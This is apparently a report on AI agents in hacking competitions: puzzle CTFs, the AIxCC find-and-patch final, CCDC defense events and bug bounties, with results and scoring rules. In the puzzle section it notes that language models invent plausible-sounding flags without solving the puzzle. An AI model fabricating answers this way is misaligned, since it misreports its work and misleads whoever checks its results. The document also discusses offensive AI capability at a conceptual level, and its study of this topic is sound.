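# AI systems in hacking competitions: fixed targets and opponents who respond

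## The contest formats and whether the opponent can respond

Hacking competitions are timed contests in which people or machines score points by finding, exploiting or repairing weaknesses in computer systems. Most are called capture the flag (CTF) because teams score by recovering hidden strings called flags. Machines first played in August 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set seven fully automatic systems against each other in Las Vegas. DARPA (2016) billed the event as the world's first all-machine hacking tournament. A second wave of entrants, based on language models, began in 2024, and by 2026 AI systems had played in high-school contests, professional events and network defense exercises.

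People tend to quote all the results as a rank among a number of teams, which hides a large difference between the events. In some events the target is fixed, while in others an opponent watches and attacks back.

### A flaw, an exploit, a patch and a flag

Suppose a web program stores private notes, and users request each note by its number. The program checks that a user has logged in, but not that the requested note belongs to that user. This omission is a flaw, or vulnerability. An exploit is an input or program that makes use of a flaw. Here, an attacker only has to open an account, log in, and request note 1, which belongs to the administrator. If contest organizers have put a long random string in note 1, that string is the flag. Nobody could guess it, so anyone who submits it must have broken in.

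A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw, in this case one added line that compares the note's owner with the person requesting it. Making the program refuse every request would also stop the attack, but the program would no longer work. Contests that reward patching therefore often test availability too, which is the degree to which the program still does its job. Some contests use no flags and instead ask for a proof of vulnerability, an input that demonstrates to the organizers that the flaw is real.

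### Agents, scaffolds and human help

An AI entrant today is usually an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a command line, reads what each command returns and chooses its next step. The software around the model, which supplies its tools and memory and divides up the work, is called the scaffold. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes a common design with a planner that keeps track of hypotheses, executors that run the commands, and a verifier that checks whether a supposed flag really came from the target. It also cites an April 2026 test on 200 puzzles from past student contests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 52% of them in Kali Linux, which comes with security tools installed, and 42.5% in a matching setup on ordinary Ubuntu Linux. Since the same model scored differently in the two setups, a contest result reflects the scaffold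 as well as the model.

The 2016 machines were cyber reasoning systems, which find, prove and patch software flaws without human help. They relied on program analysis and fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one crashes it) and contained no language models.

How much people helped also matters. An entry is autonomous if nobody touches the system after the start, and assisted if people steer or check it. Entries in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a DARPA contest that ended in 2025, were autonomous. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that teams could not interact with their systems after deployment, so a single failure could stop a system for good. By contrast, a team called Blue Water used both a person and an agent that year at the finals of the DEF CON CTF, widely regarded as the most prestigious hacking contest. According to SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals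 2025* (2025), the Blue Water player would start the agent on a puzzle, leave it to work alone, and attack the same puzzle by hand.

Many entries are harder to classify. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, entered Claude in seven contests in 2025. In one, for high-school students, a researcher typed puzzles into a chat window for part of the time, and at other times Claude worked in Kali Linux. In another, the researcher launched a script 32 minutes late and then did other things while Claude played. Some teams also mix humans and agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that 54 teams in the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, run by the training company Hack The Box, included a total of 93 designated agent accounts. An agent's skill can't be inferred from the rank of a mixed team, because the humans also contribute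 to the result.

### Five kinds of contest

In a puzzle contest, which players usually call jeopardy-style, the organizers post separate challenges and give the entrant files to download or the address of a vulnerable program. According to *Cyber Security Competitions*, a guide from the makers of the contest platform CTFd, solving a challenge reveals a flag that earns points, with harder challenges usually worth more. AI systems have faced sets of 20 to more than 60 challenges. Other teams can solve more challenges or solve them faster, which affects the ranking in some events, but they can't change the entrant's challenges or interfere with the entrant.

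In find-and-patch contests, competing systems receive a body of code instead. AIxCC is the one large example. According to the official guide to its final (AIxCC, 2025), each system receives a series of challenges, sometimes several at once, with limited time for each. Each challenge is an open-source software project. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines two forms of challenge, a full scan of the entire code base and a delta scan of a base version plus a set of recent changes. The organizers plant flaws in the code, and DARPA also gives credit for real ones that nobody planted. Systems earn points for proofs of vulnerability, for patches, for judging whether a given bug report is correct, and for bundling the pieces that belong together. Any input that crashes the target counts as a proof, according to lkmidas (2025), a participant.

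AIxCC is easy to confuse with the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge because DARPA ran both and both had seven finalists. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by one of the AIxCC finalist teams, stresses that AIxCC was more realistic, since it used real open-source software in 2025 instead of the simplified programs of 2016. When judging a result, it matters at least as much that the 2016 machines attacked each other, while the 2025 systems worked on code that the organizers supplied.

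In a bug bounty, an organization pays outsiders to report flaws in its systems. Hunters receive a scope, which lists the websites, apps and other systems they may test, all of them real and in daily use. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others, ranks hunters by points called reputation. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a hunter starts at 100 and gains 7 for a report that the organization accepts, plus 10 to 50 depending on how the payment compares with that organization's average. A hunter loses 5 points for a report that doesn't apply and 10 for spam. Accepted reports change the target, since HackerOne's *Report States* defines a "triaged" report as one whose flaw is on its way to being fixed. A second hunter who reports the same flaw gets at most 2 points.

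In live defense contests, entrants run a computer network while attackers try to break into it. The main series is the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), for American students. According to Stanford Applied Cyber's *Cyber Defense*, each team of eight takes over a company network, typically half Linux and half Windows, that starts in the same state for every team. The team has to keep web sites, mail servers and other services running while also doing office work, such as setting up a new service or documenting a security policy. The attackers are a red team of professionals, and the defenders, known as blue teams, do not attack anyone. Blue teams lose points whenever the red team gains access and steals data, a red team leader told The New York Times in an article reprinted by The Star as *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026).

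In attack-defense contests, each team runs a copy of the same vulnerable services, patches its own copy and steals flags from the others. The organizers place new flags after every round, a fixed interval also called a tick. Teams score points for capturing flags, for defending successfully and usually for keeping their services available. A contest can have as few as two teams, as in the matches between AI agents that Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) staged on a Hack The Box platform for *Cybersecurity AI*. Each team had 15 minutes and full control of one machine, and was given only the network address of the opponent's identical machine.

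A single event can include several formats, so you can't tell from its name which one an AI played. DEF CON's qualifying round is a puzzle contest. Its final is mainly attack-defense but also includes LiveCTF, in which two players race on camera to solve the same puzzle. AI systems have competed in all three: Claude in the April 2025 qualifier, Blue Water's agent in LiveCTF, and Mayhem, the machine that won the Cyber Grand Challenge, in the main attack-defense game in August 2016.

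### Static targets and responding opponents

A static target is a puzzle, program or system that nobody changes in response to the entrant's moves during the contest. A responding opponent is a person or machine that detects those moves and patches, adapts or counterattacks while the contest is running, so an exploit that works at noon may fail by one o'clock.

In a puzzle contest, a working exploit keeps working and its points are safe. A rival who solves the same puzzle takes nothing away except perhaps a place in the ranking. The code supplied in AIxCC also stayed fixed, but teams could affect each other's scores. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), by one of the finalists, notes that one team's proof of vulnerability can get past another team's patch and reduce the patching team's accuracy. This interaction affects scoring, but no rival rewrites the code that a system is working on.

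Bug bounties are hard to classify because the target can change even though the hunter has no opponent. The system's owner may well repair it soon after the hunter reports an exploit, and the exploit then stops working. But the owner invited the report, pays for it, and gains nothing if the hunter drops in the ranking.

In an attack-defense game, a rival may record a team's attack, patch the hole it used, and launch the same exploit at everyone else, including the team that wrote it. Opponents also respond in live defense events, where the red team tries another way in when the defenders block one. Anthropic makes this distinction among the seven competitions it lists. In the two CCDC events, a red team attacked in a live, dynamic way, while the other five competitions offered a static set of challenges.

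The format determines what an opponent may do, but the result of a live contest also depends on how hard the opponent tries and how skilled it is. Anthropic reports that in the first of its CCDC events, the red team attacked Claude less aggressively than it attacked the human teams. In the matches run by Balassone and colleagues, the most common outcome was a draw in which neither side captured a flag, so many of the defenses never faced a successful attack.

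### Why it might matter

A team that solves a puzzle scores once and keeps the points. In attack-defense play, the flags change every round, so an exploit keeps scoring only while rivals leave the hole open, and using it reveals it to them. At the 2025 DEF CON final, the SRLabs author's team faced a service that required knowledge of audio modulation, which nobody on the team had, so they recorded another team's working attack and replayed it.

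A defender can also be predictable, and an attacker, unlike a fixed puzzle, can exploit that. If an automated blue team always restores a broken server from the same backup, or always changes passwords in the same order, an attacker who notices the pattern can prepare for the next step.

A mistake on a static target mostly wastes time, but an opponent who responds can exploit it. The Star reports that at the national CCDC final in April 2026, an AI agent noticed that a blue team had just loaded new software onto a machine, while the attacker it worked for was out getting lunch. The agent found the default password in a database, broke in and passed the password on to other agents.

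None of this shows that AI systems do worse against opponents who respond. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) come close to assuming it in *Cybersecurity AI*. They work for Alias Robotics, whose agent won several puzzle contests, and they argue that such contests are now a solved game and that the field should move to attack-defense, which they say tests abilities that "remain uniquely human, for now". Puzzle wins can't support that last claim, because they aren't evidence about live play.

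The opposite may sometimes be true, because machines respond quickly and opponents vary in skill. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge for DARPA, predicted that Mayhem would do badly against the human teams in 2016, but he thought automation could have an advantage in the first few minutes. A weak opponent may also leave an obvious vulnerability open for hours, which makes it easier to beat than a fixed puzzle that an expert has made too hard for nearly everyone. Results from actual events are needed to show which of these effects is stronger.

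### The events from 2016 to 2026

Some entries in the table below need explanation. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, put agents into two large puzzle contests in 2025, AI vs Humans and Cyber Apocalypse. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* covers both. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) records an earlier contest at New York University that accepted both autonomous and assisted entries. The NeuroGrid contest of November 2025 had a division for AI teams, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) notes that people oversaw them, so they count as assisted. Dataconomy (2025) is a weak source for the agent Xbow's place on HackerOne's leaderboard and is used here only to date the entry. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) contains 20-minute matches between models, which are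 closer to laboratory tests than to public events. The account of the 2026 Western CCDC final comes from a red team member, qweary (2026), who writes in *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* that the all-Claude team defended the same infrastructure and received the same tasks as the students.

Codegate, in Seoul, is hard to classify. The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026) describes an "AI Hacker" that looked for flaws and patches as a special guest alongside human experts, but does not make clear whether those experts could do anything to affect it.

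Eight of the 21 rows have an opponent who could respond. The AI only defended in four of these, all CCDC events.

| When | Event | Format | Who played | Could an opponent respond? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2016 | Cyber Grand Challenge final | Attack-defense | Seven autonomous cyber reasoning systems | Yes, rival machines | DARPA |
| Aug 2016 | DEF CON CTF final | Attack-defense | Mayhem against human teams | Yes, human teams | DARPA |
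| 2024 | CSAW LLM Attack Challenge | Puzzle | Autonomous and assisted language-model entries | No | *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* |
| Feb 2025 | Western CCDC qualifier | Live defense | Claude beside student teams | Yes, but the red team pressed Claude less | Anthropic |
| Mar 2025 | PicoCTF | Puzzle | Claude, partly assisted, among human teams | No | Anthropic |
| Mar 2025 | AI vs Humans | Puzzle | AI agents and human teams | No | The Decoder |
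| Mar 2025 | Western CCDC final | Live defense | Claude beside student teams | Yes, human red team | Anthropic |
| 2025 | Cyber Apocalypse | Puzzle | AI agents and human teams | No | Shapira |
| Apr 2025 | PlaidCTF; DEF CON qualifier | Puzzle | Claude among human teams | No | Anthropic |
| Jun 2025 | Airbnb's invitational | Puzzle | Claude among technology company teams | No | Anthropic |
| 2025 | HackerOne leaderboard | Bug bounty | Xbow among other hunters | No, though owners repair what hunters report | Dataconomy |
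| 2025 | AIxCC final | Find-and-patch | Seven autonomous cyber reasoning systems | No, though rivals' proofs could count against a patch | Trail of Bits |
| Aug 2025 | LiveCTF at the DEF CON final | Puzzle, one against one | Blue Water's player with an agent, against other teams' players | No | SRLabs |
| 2025 | Hack The Box attack-defense matches | Attack-defense | Teams of Claude agents against each other | Yes, rival agents | Balassone and colleagues |
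| 2025 | CAIBench matches | Attack-defense | Language models against each other | Yes, rival agents | *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* |
| Nov 2025 | NeuroGrid | Puzzle | Assisted AI teams and human-only teams | No | Help Net Security |
| Mar 2026 | Western CCDC final | Live defense | All-Claude team beside student teams | Yes, red team | qweary |
| Apr 2026 | National CCDC final | Live defense | All-Claude team beside ten student teams | Yes, human red team with AI tools | The Star |
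| 2026 | BSidesSF CTF | Puzzle | Veria Labs' multi-model agent among other teams | No | Shapira |
| 2026 | Global Cyber Skills Benchmark | Puzzle | Human teams, some with agent accounts | No | Help Net Security |
| Jul 2026 | Codegate | Guest showcase | An autonomous agent beside human experts | Unclear | The Korea Times |

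## AI entrants in puzzle-style capture-the-flag contests

AI systems have entered puzzle contests more often than any other kind of hacking competition. The format suits them because a flag is either right or wrong and following a wrong lead wastes only time. But the puzzles range from school exercises to problems most professionals can't solve. Within five weeks in spring 2025, Claude solved 19 of 20 puzzles in one contest and none in two others.

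### How an agent works through a puzzle

Most puzzles belong to one of a few categories. In cryptography, the player recovers a badly encrypted message. In reverse engineering, the player works out what a program does without its source code. In forensics, the player looks for the flag in evidence such as a disk image or a recording of network traffic. In web puzzles, the player gets the flag by exploiting a flaw in a live website.

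An agent approaches every challenge the same way, by running commands and reading the results in a loop. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) calls this loop "plan, act, observe". The agent stops when it submits a valid flag or runs out of turns or money.

Suppose the puzzle is a picture file that won't open. The agent reads the description, then looks at the file's size, type and first few bytes. It might guess that those bytes are damaged, and test this by writing a few lines of code to repair them and trying to open the picture again. If the picture opens, the flag may be written across it. If not, the agent can use the error message to make its next guess.

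Flags often consist of readable words that fit the puzzle's theme, so a language model can make up a plausible one without solving the puzzle, which complicates checking. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, quote the maker of an agent called Imperturbable, who spent 17 hours on it. Much of his work on the prompts aimed to stop the model from guessing flags by their meaning and to make it inspect the task before choosing a strategy.

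CAI (Cybersecurity AI), Alias Robotics' agent, checked its answer more carefully in one reverse engineering puzzle. The rules forbade running the program, and the agent found the flag in the program's readable text. It then searched again under another text encoding, in case there was a second candidate. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the whole solve took 6 minutes and 38 seconds.

### Tools, copies, models and memory

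Tang and colleagues ran four agents, each with three Claude models, on 17 new puzzles. The first agent in the table below is a commercial one that they don't name. Claude Code is Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and the other two come from research on capture-the-flag contests.

| Puzzles solved, out of 17 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
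| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Sonnet 4.5 solved between 3 and 12 puzzles, depending on the scaffold. Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller model, solved no more than 3 with any scaffold. The agents that did well could plan over many steps and had tools for interacting with a running program or website.

A good scaffold doesn't have to be elaborate. In the AI vs Humans contest of March 2025, Alias Robotics entered CAI, which had taken about 500 hours to develop, and Palisade Research entered an off-the-shelf Claude Code with some instructions about CTF puzzles. They finished one place apart. A week later, in Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved 20 puzzles, Palisade's Claude Code solved 5, and Palisade's two other agents solved 3 and 2. Those scores are a poor measure of the models, because about two-thirds of the puzzles required interacting with an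 external machine, and Petrov and Volkov of Palisade say their scaffold wasn't designed for that.

Builders can also run several copies of an AI at once. In AI vs Humans, Anthropic had multiple copies of Claude working on different puzzles, and afterwards wondered whether one copy for each of the 20 puzzles would have been even faster. A static target helps most here, because the copies can't alert a defender and a failed attempt by one leaves the puzzle unchanged for the next. Only the budget limits how many copies a builder can run.

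Several models can share the work too. Veria Labs' entry in the 2026 BSidesSF contest did this, and so does CAI, which runs mainly on Alias Robotics' own model, alias1, and hands over to another company's model for a few steps when alias1 seems unsure. One sign of uncertainty is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}=\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_N\right)^{-1/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's output, and $p_1$ to $p_N$ are the probabilities the model gave each token, given the text before it. Perplexity is 1 if the model gives every token a probability of 1, and 2 if it chooses between two equally likely tokens at every step. In the session that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues show, the average perplexity was 1.21, and a spike triggered the second model. CAI combines perplexity with the model's own estimate of its confidence about the task.

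The paper is inconsistent about when the switch happens. In the text, it happens when the combined uncertainty rises above a threshold, but in a graph caption, it happens below one. The first reading fits the purpose better. The company says the method cuts the cost of a billion tokens from $5,940 to $119, but it counts its own model as free in that calculation.

Contests that last for days produce more text than a model can take in at once. Anthropic told Claude to summarize its progress in a file whenever it neared this limit, then continue from the summary. Alias Robotics rebuilt CAI during 2025 so that it could save its state, recover from errors and run for 48 hours.

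### Where agents get stuck

Tang and colleagues found that agents failed mostly by repeating earlier steps or running into the limits of their tools. With Haiku 3.5, an agent would often return to the start, reread the puzzle and repeat its first steps, losing what it had already found. The NYU agent solved no web puzzles because its network tool couldn't hold an interactive session. Agents limited by their tools in this way can spend the rest of their budget trying to fix something outside their control.

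One reverse engineering puzzle combined both problems. The program opened a window and revealed the flag to anyone who typed the right password. It crashed because the agent's sandbox had no display, and the agent used up its budget trying to make it run. On a second attempt, a person told the agent to study the code without running it, supplied a word list that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the code. The agent did the rest and solved the puzzle.

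The agents did best on puzzles that could be solved by writing and running a program. Four of the twelve agent-model combinations solved every cryptography puzzle, while reverse engineering was the category where humans had the higher solve rate. Anthropic saw less of a contrast and reports that Claude usually struggled with the same puzzles as everyone else. Both findings may be right, because an agent with poor tools will fail at tasks that a person finds merely tedious, and a better scaffold removes those failures.

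### AI vs Humans and Cyber Apocalypse

Palisade Research and Hack The Box held the AI vs Humans contest on 14–16 March 2025 and made it easy for agents to enter. All 20 puzzles were cryptography or reverse engineering, and players could solve them on their own machines. Palisade set the difficulty so that one of its older agents would solve about half.

Petrov and Volkov report that 403 teams registered and 158 solved at least one puzzle: 152 human teams and six AI teams. The ranking lists seven AI agents because Palisade ran two. Four agents solved 19 puzzles each and were ranked by speed: CAI came 20th, Palisade's Claude Code 21st, an entry called FCT 30th and Imperturbable 33rd. The other three solved 18, 14 and 14. Other accounts give different totals, but these come from the event's organizers.

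CAI finished twentieth, in the top 5% of registered teams. A fairer comparison leaves out the teams that solved nothing, which puts CAI in the top 13%. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that 19 human teams solved all 20 puzzles, so CAI was the fastest of the teams that missed one.

No agent solved the last puzzle, and only about 14% of human teams did, by Anthropic's count. Hack The Box guesses that the agents failed because the puzzle required inspecting the memory of a running program, or because its code was too heavily scrambled. The first guess assumes that agents read code without running it, but an agent with a command line can run code.

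FCT was almost certainly Claude, because it came from a frontier AI laboratory and its 30th place with 19 solves matches the result Anthropic reports for Claude. Claude lost several places because the researcher started late. When Anthropic shifted Claude's solve times 32 minutes earlier, Claude kept level with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes and would have finished 22nd. Anthropic says this would have made Claude the best AI entry, but that seems to conflict with Petrov and Volkov's ranking, in which two other agents finished above 22nd place.

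The speed of the humans surprised the organizers more. Some of the top players told Petrov and Volkov that they had years of experience and recognized the standard techniques. If experts already know the techniques needed to solve a contest's puzzles, a model is likely to have learned them too.

Cyber Apocalypse, on 21–26 March, was a regular Hack The Box event with a wider range of puzzles. Of 8,129 registered teams, 3,994 solved at least one. CAI was again the best agent, solving 20 of 62 puzzles and finishing 859th. *CAI* (2025), Alias Robotics' paper on the agent, reports that it stood 22nd after three hours, with 30 of the 77 flags (some puzzles had more than one), and that the team then stopped it. Its final rank therefore reflects only three hours of play in a contest that lasted for days. CAI might not have stayed near 22nd if it had continued, since every team solves its easiest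 puzzles first.

Petrov and Volkov also used this contest to estimate the AI's time horizon, a measure from the research organization METR of how long a task takes humans when an AI succeeds at it half the time. Their estimate was about one hour of a median participant's time. Their abstract says that agents can "reliably" solve such puzzles, which is too strong for a 50% success rate. The time is also measured from a player's first look at the puzzle to the submission of the flag, so it includes any time the player spends sleeping or working on something else.

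### Airbnb, PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier

About 180 teams from technology companies, each with up to five people, took part in Airbnb's invitational in June 2025. Claude solved 13 of the 30 puzzles in the first hour and rose to 4th place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. Anthropic presents this mainly as evidence of speed, and it is, but Claude's rank after the first hour was a poor guide to its final rank.

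Claude solved no challenges at PlaidCTF on 4 April or at the DEF CON qualifier on 12–14 April, two contests that attract the best teams in the world. About 70% of the teams that entered PlaidCTF also solved none.

A score of zero also shows only that Claude couldn't solve the easiest puzzle it tried, not whether it came close. AI vs Humans had the reverse problem, because four agents solved all but the same one puzzle and only speed could separate them. Claude solved half the puzzles in Airbnb's contest, so that result is a better measure of its ability at the time than any of the other three.

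### NeuroGrid

In November 2025, Hack The Box gave AI-assisted teams and human-only teams 72 hours to solve the same 36 puzzles. According to Help Net Security, 120 AI-assisted and 958 human-only teams were active. The AI-assisted teams solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. Among the top 5% of each group, the ratio was 1.69. However, the best human-only team solved all 36 puzzles, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

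The 3.2 ratio is the most likely of the three figures to be quoted, but it is the least informative. Only 46% of the human-only teams solved even one puzzle, against 73% of the AI-assisted teams, so the many teams that solved nothing lower the human average. Teams were also not assigned to the two groups at random, and someone who connects an agent to a contest platform is probably not a typical beginner. Because people oversaw the AI teams, the ratio compares people using agents with people working without them.

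The comparison among the top teams has fewer of these problems, though it includes only a handful of teams. According to Help Net Security, the AI-assisted teams in this group worked three to four times faster. Still, three of the 36 puzzles went unsolved by every AI team. AI's advantage was largest on puzzles of medium difficulty and in areas such as secure coding and blockchain, and it nearly disappeared among the best teams in reverse engineering.

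### A contest with fresh puzzles

Tang and colleagues tested twelve combinations of agent and model on 17 puzzles from a contest held on a university campus, with 95 participants and a 24-hour limit. The organizers had all the puzzles written for the event, so no model's training data could have included the answers. Most of the puzzles were slightly harder than those in a typical university contest, and two or three approached DEF CON level.

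The proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 played without human help and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. Model fees came to $96.32. The result is strong, but the field was modest, since 17 of the 41 study participants had never played a CTF before and only three counted as experts. It was also the best of twelve attempts, half of which solved three puzzles or fewer.

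All the human players in the study could also use a chat assistant with a choice of models, and the researchers analyzed 2,299 of the messages. Many teams first asked for help with small tasks and later handed over whole puzzles. The weaker players wrote vague requests and repeated them, hoping for a better answer. Tang and colleagues conclude that the players' prompts often limited the models more than the models' reasoning did, and that autonomous agents did better partly because they write their own prompts.

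The researchers then asked the makers of the proprietary agent to retry the five puzzles it had failed, this time with a person watching and stepping in. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700, higher than any human team's. The comparison wasn't fair, because the human teams got no second attempt. Puzzles were worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points, so the two extra ones must have been an easy one and a medium one. The person helped the agent get past obstacles in its environment, and the one hard puzzle it had missed stayed unsolved.

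### The 2026 contests

By 2026 it had become harder to separate human teams from AI teams. In Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark that year, 46 of the 93 designated agent accounts were active. Help Net Security reports that agent accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags, and that 17 of the top 25 teams had at least one agent account. Fifteen teams solved every puzzle, compared with three in 2025 and two in 2024. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the contest, down from 26 hours in 2024.

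The puzzles, the participants and their preparation changed as well, so the agents may not account for all of this. Hack The Box says that it can't separate the causes with its data. Strong teams may simply have been the first to adopt agents. The 4.2% could also understate the use of AI, since a player who gets a flag from an agent can submit it from an ordinary account.

The final of Codegate, in Seoul on 23–24 July, gives a cleaner test of an autonomous agent. *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경* (김, 2026), a report from the hall for ZDNet Korea, describes an ordinary puzzle contest. The general division ran for 24 hours, with 20 human teams competing against "AI Hacker", a system that analyzed the puzzles, planned and looked for flaws without human intervention. KAIST, a Korean university, developed it with the Codegate Security Forum, according to *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지* (박,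 2026). The human teams came from eight countries, and all but the previous year's winner had qualified from an online round. In all, 3,333 people took part in the preliminaries.

유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reported for the Korean outlet Newsway that AI Hacker finished 18th in a hacking contest. It was also 18th after an hour, with 750 points. Three hours later it was 7th, and one of the organizers' staff said it had briefly been higher.

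This rise and fall is partly due to the rules. A puzzle at Codegate loses value with every team that solves it, so an entrant that collects easy flags early loses points as other teams solve the same puzzles. The organizers' staff also told 김 that many teams had solved puzzles but were holding back their answers to check them first. The 7th place therefore overstated how well AI Hacker was doing against the other teams. Still, AI Hacker did solve puzzles in a final for teams of this standard, which is more than Claude managed in the DEF CON qualifier 15 months earlier, though the two contests had different puzzles and can't be compared directly.

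In August an AI-assisted team won a smaller contest, the Car Hacking Village CTF in Las Vegas. AUTOCRYPT (2026), a vehicle security company, announced in a press release that its team had placed first of 83 and solved every challenge in 25 of the 50 hours. Several agents looked for flaws in parallel, and the company's researchers decided what to do with the findings. AUTOCRYPT did not say how much of the work the agents did.

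### Is the puzzle contest a solved game?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues claim that well-built agents have solved puzzle-style contests. They cite five events from 2025: AI vs Humans, Cyber Apocalypse, the Dragos contest on industrial control systems, Pointer Overflow and NeuroGrid. Their agent, CAI, briefly led the Dragos contest and finished 6th of more than 1,000 teams. It finished 21st of 635 teams at Pointer Overflow, and won the AI division and $50,000 at NeuroGrid.

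The team running CAI attributes its lower final ranks to their own decision to pause the agent. This is clearly true of Cyber Apocalypse. It explains the Dragos result less well, because CAI kept running there until hour 24 but scored its last points after 20.3 hours. By then it had solved 32 of 34 puzzles, and three human teams went on to solve one that it couldn't. CAI also wasn't autonomous at Dragos. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) say in *Cybersecurity AI in OT* that people fetched the puzzles, submitted the flags and gave minimal hints. They also say that the agent used every official hint, which lost it points, so its score somewhat understates its speed.

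At Pointer Overflow, CAI joined on day 51 of 64, played for 24 hours over a 60-hour period, and left 27% of the puzzles unsolved. The company argues that CAI would have reached the maximum score about 80 hours after joining, with about 48 hours of play in total. This assumes that CAI could have solved all the remaining puzzles, and the Airbnb and Dragos results are both evidence against that.

The claim that CAI is 20 times faster than humans is based on a comparison with another AI entry. According to the paper's discussion, CAI reached 10,517 points at NeuroGrid in 64 minutes, while human teams needed more than 24 hours. But in the paper's account of the event, the team that needed that long was a rival in a field of 155 AI teams.

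Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concede a "last 5% problem" and say that CAI kept failing at puzzles that depend on cultural knowledge, are deliberately obscured, or have several stages with hidden connections. Five percent is a fair estimate for the events they entered, but such puzzles can make up most of the set in the hardest contests. None of their five events was PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, so "solved" describes the open contests of moderate difficulty that make up much of the calendar, and even there the best human teams usually finished ahead.

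Newer models have solved more puzzles. In the table from the campus contest, for example, the same proprietary agent solved 3 with Haiku 3.5 and 12 with Sonnet 4.5. Claude's two zeros date from April 2025 and can't be used to predict how a 2026 model would do. The organizers of the DEF CON qualifier evidently expected better results from AI. 이 reports in *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록* that the May 2026 round, in which 686 teams competed for 12 places in the final, restricted solving puzzles by AI alone and penalized teams for it. The article mentions no autonomous entrant, and the rule would have made the ranking a poor test of one.

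Rank has also become a less reliable measure of progress, because human teams now use the same models. According to 유, the strategy of combining several AI models decided who won at Codegate. AI Hacker placed 18th among teams that also used AI, so an agent could improve a great deal from one year to the next without rising in rank.

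## The AI Cyber Challenge final of 2025

The final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) rewarded repairing flaws as well as proving they existed, whereas puzzle contests reward only breaking in. A patch could earn three times as many points as a proof that the flaw existed. DARPA ran the challenge with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final. The finalists' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025. On 8 August, DARPA announced that Team Atlanta had won the $4 million first prize, ahead of Trail of Bits ($3 million) and Theori ($1.5 million).

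The most detailed account comes from Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. They read the source code of all seven systems, worked through the organizers' database and consulted the organizers and every team. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, home of the winning team, and others at Kudu Dynamics, which helped run the contest, but they are frank about the faults of both.

### The task

The organizers built 48 scored challenges from 24 open-source projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The projects included curl, which transfers data over the internet, Wireshark, which displays network traffic, and some healthcare software. The smallest had 16,000 lines of code and the largest 4.9 million. The organizers planted 63 flaws, modeling most of them on old, published flaws but writing them by hand so that a language model couldn't recall the answer from its training data. Eight challenges contained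 no planted flaw, so a system could score on them only by finding a real one.

Systems had 12 hours to search a whole project in each of the 16 full scans. They had six hours for each of the 32 delta scans, in which only flaws that a recent change had introduced or exposed counted. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the example of a change to a setting that switches on old, faulty code. The flaw already existed, but it counts because nobody could trigger it before the change.

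Every scored challenge came with at least one harness, a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to part of the project, such as the function that opens a PDF file. A proof of vulnerability was a string of bytes that made the harness crash. Checks called sanitizers stopped the program when it did something dangerous that might not otherwise crash it, such as reading past the end of a block of memory. Requiring a crash made proofs easy to verify but limited what the contest could measure. The missing check in the notes program at the start of this report would not have counted, because showing someone another user's note doesn't crash anything.

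When the round opened, the organizers cut the teams off from their own cloud accounts. Each system had a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. It could reach the organizers' server, approved language models and whatever it needed to build and run the code, but not the rest of the internet.

### How the scoring worked

A proof was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. The organizers also sent out 13 bug reports, five of them false, and a correct verdict on one earned up to 1 point. These values fell steadily to half by the deadline. Zhang and colleagues give the factor as

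$$\tau = 0.5+\frac{\text{time remaining}}{2\times\text{time allowed}}$$

A bundle linked submissions that a system had classified as concerning the same flaw. Linking a proof to a patch earned half of their combined value. Linking one of the organizers' bug reports to a proof added 1 point, and linking it to a patch added 2. If any link was wrong, the system lost the bundle's total instead of gaining it, so a bundle could score from −7 to 7.

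The organizers then multiplied a system's total on each challenge by an accuracy factor, in which $r$ is the share of its counted submissions that were accurate:

$$AM = 1-(1-r)^4$$

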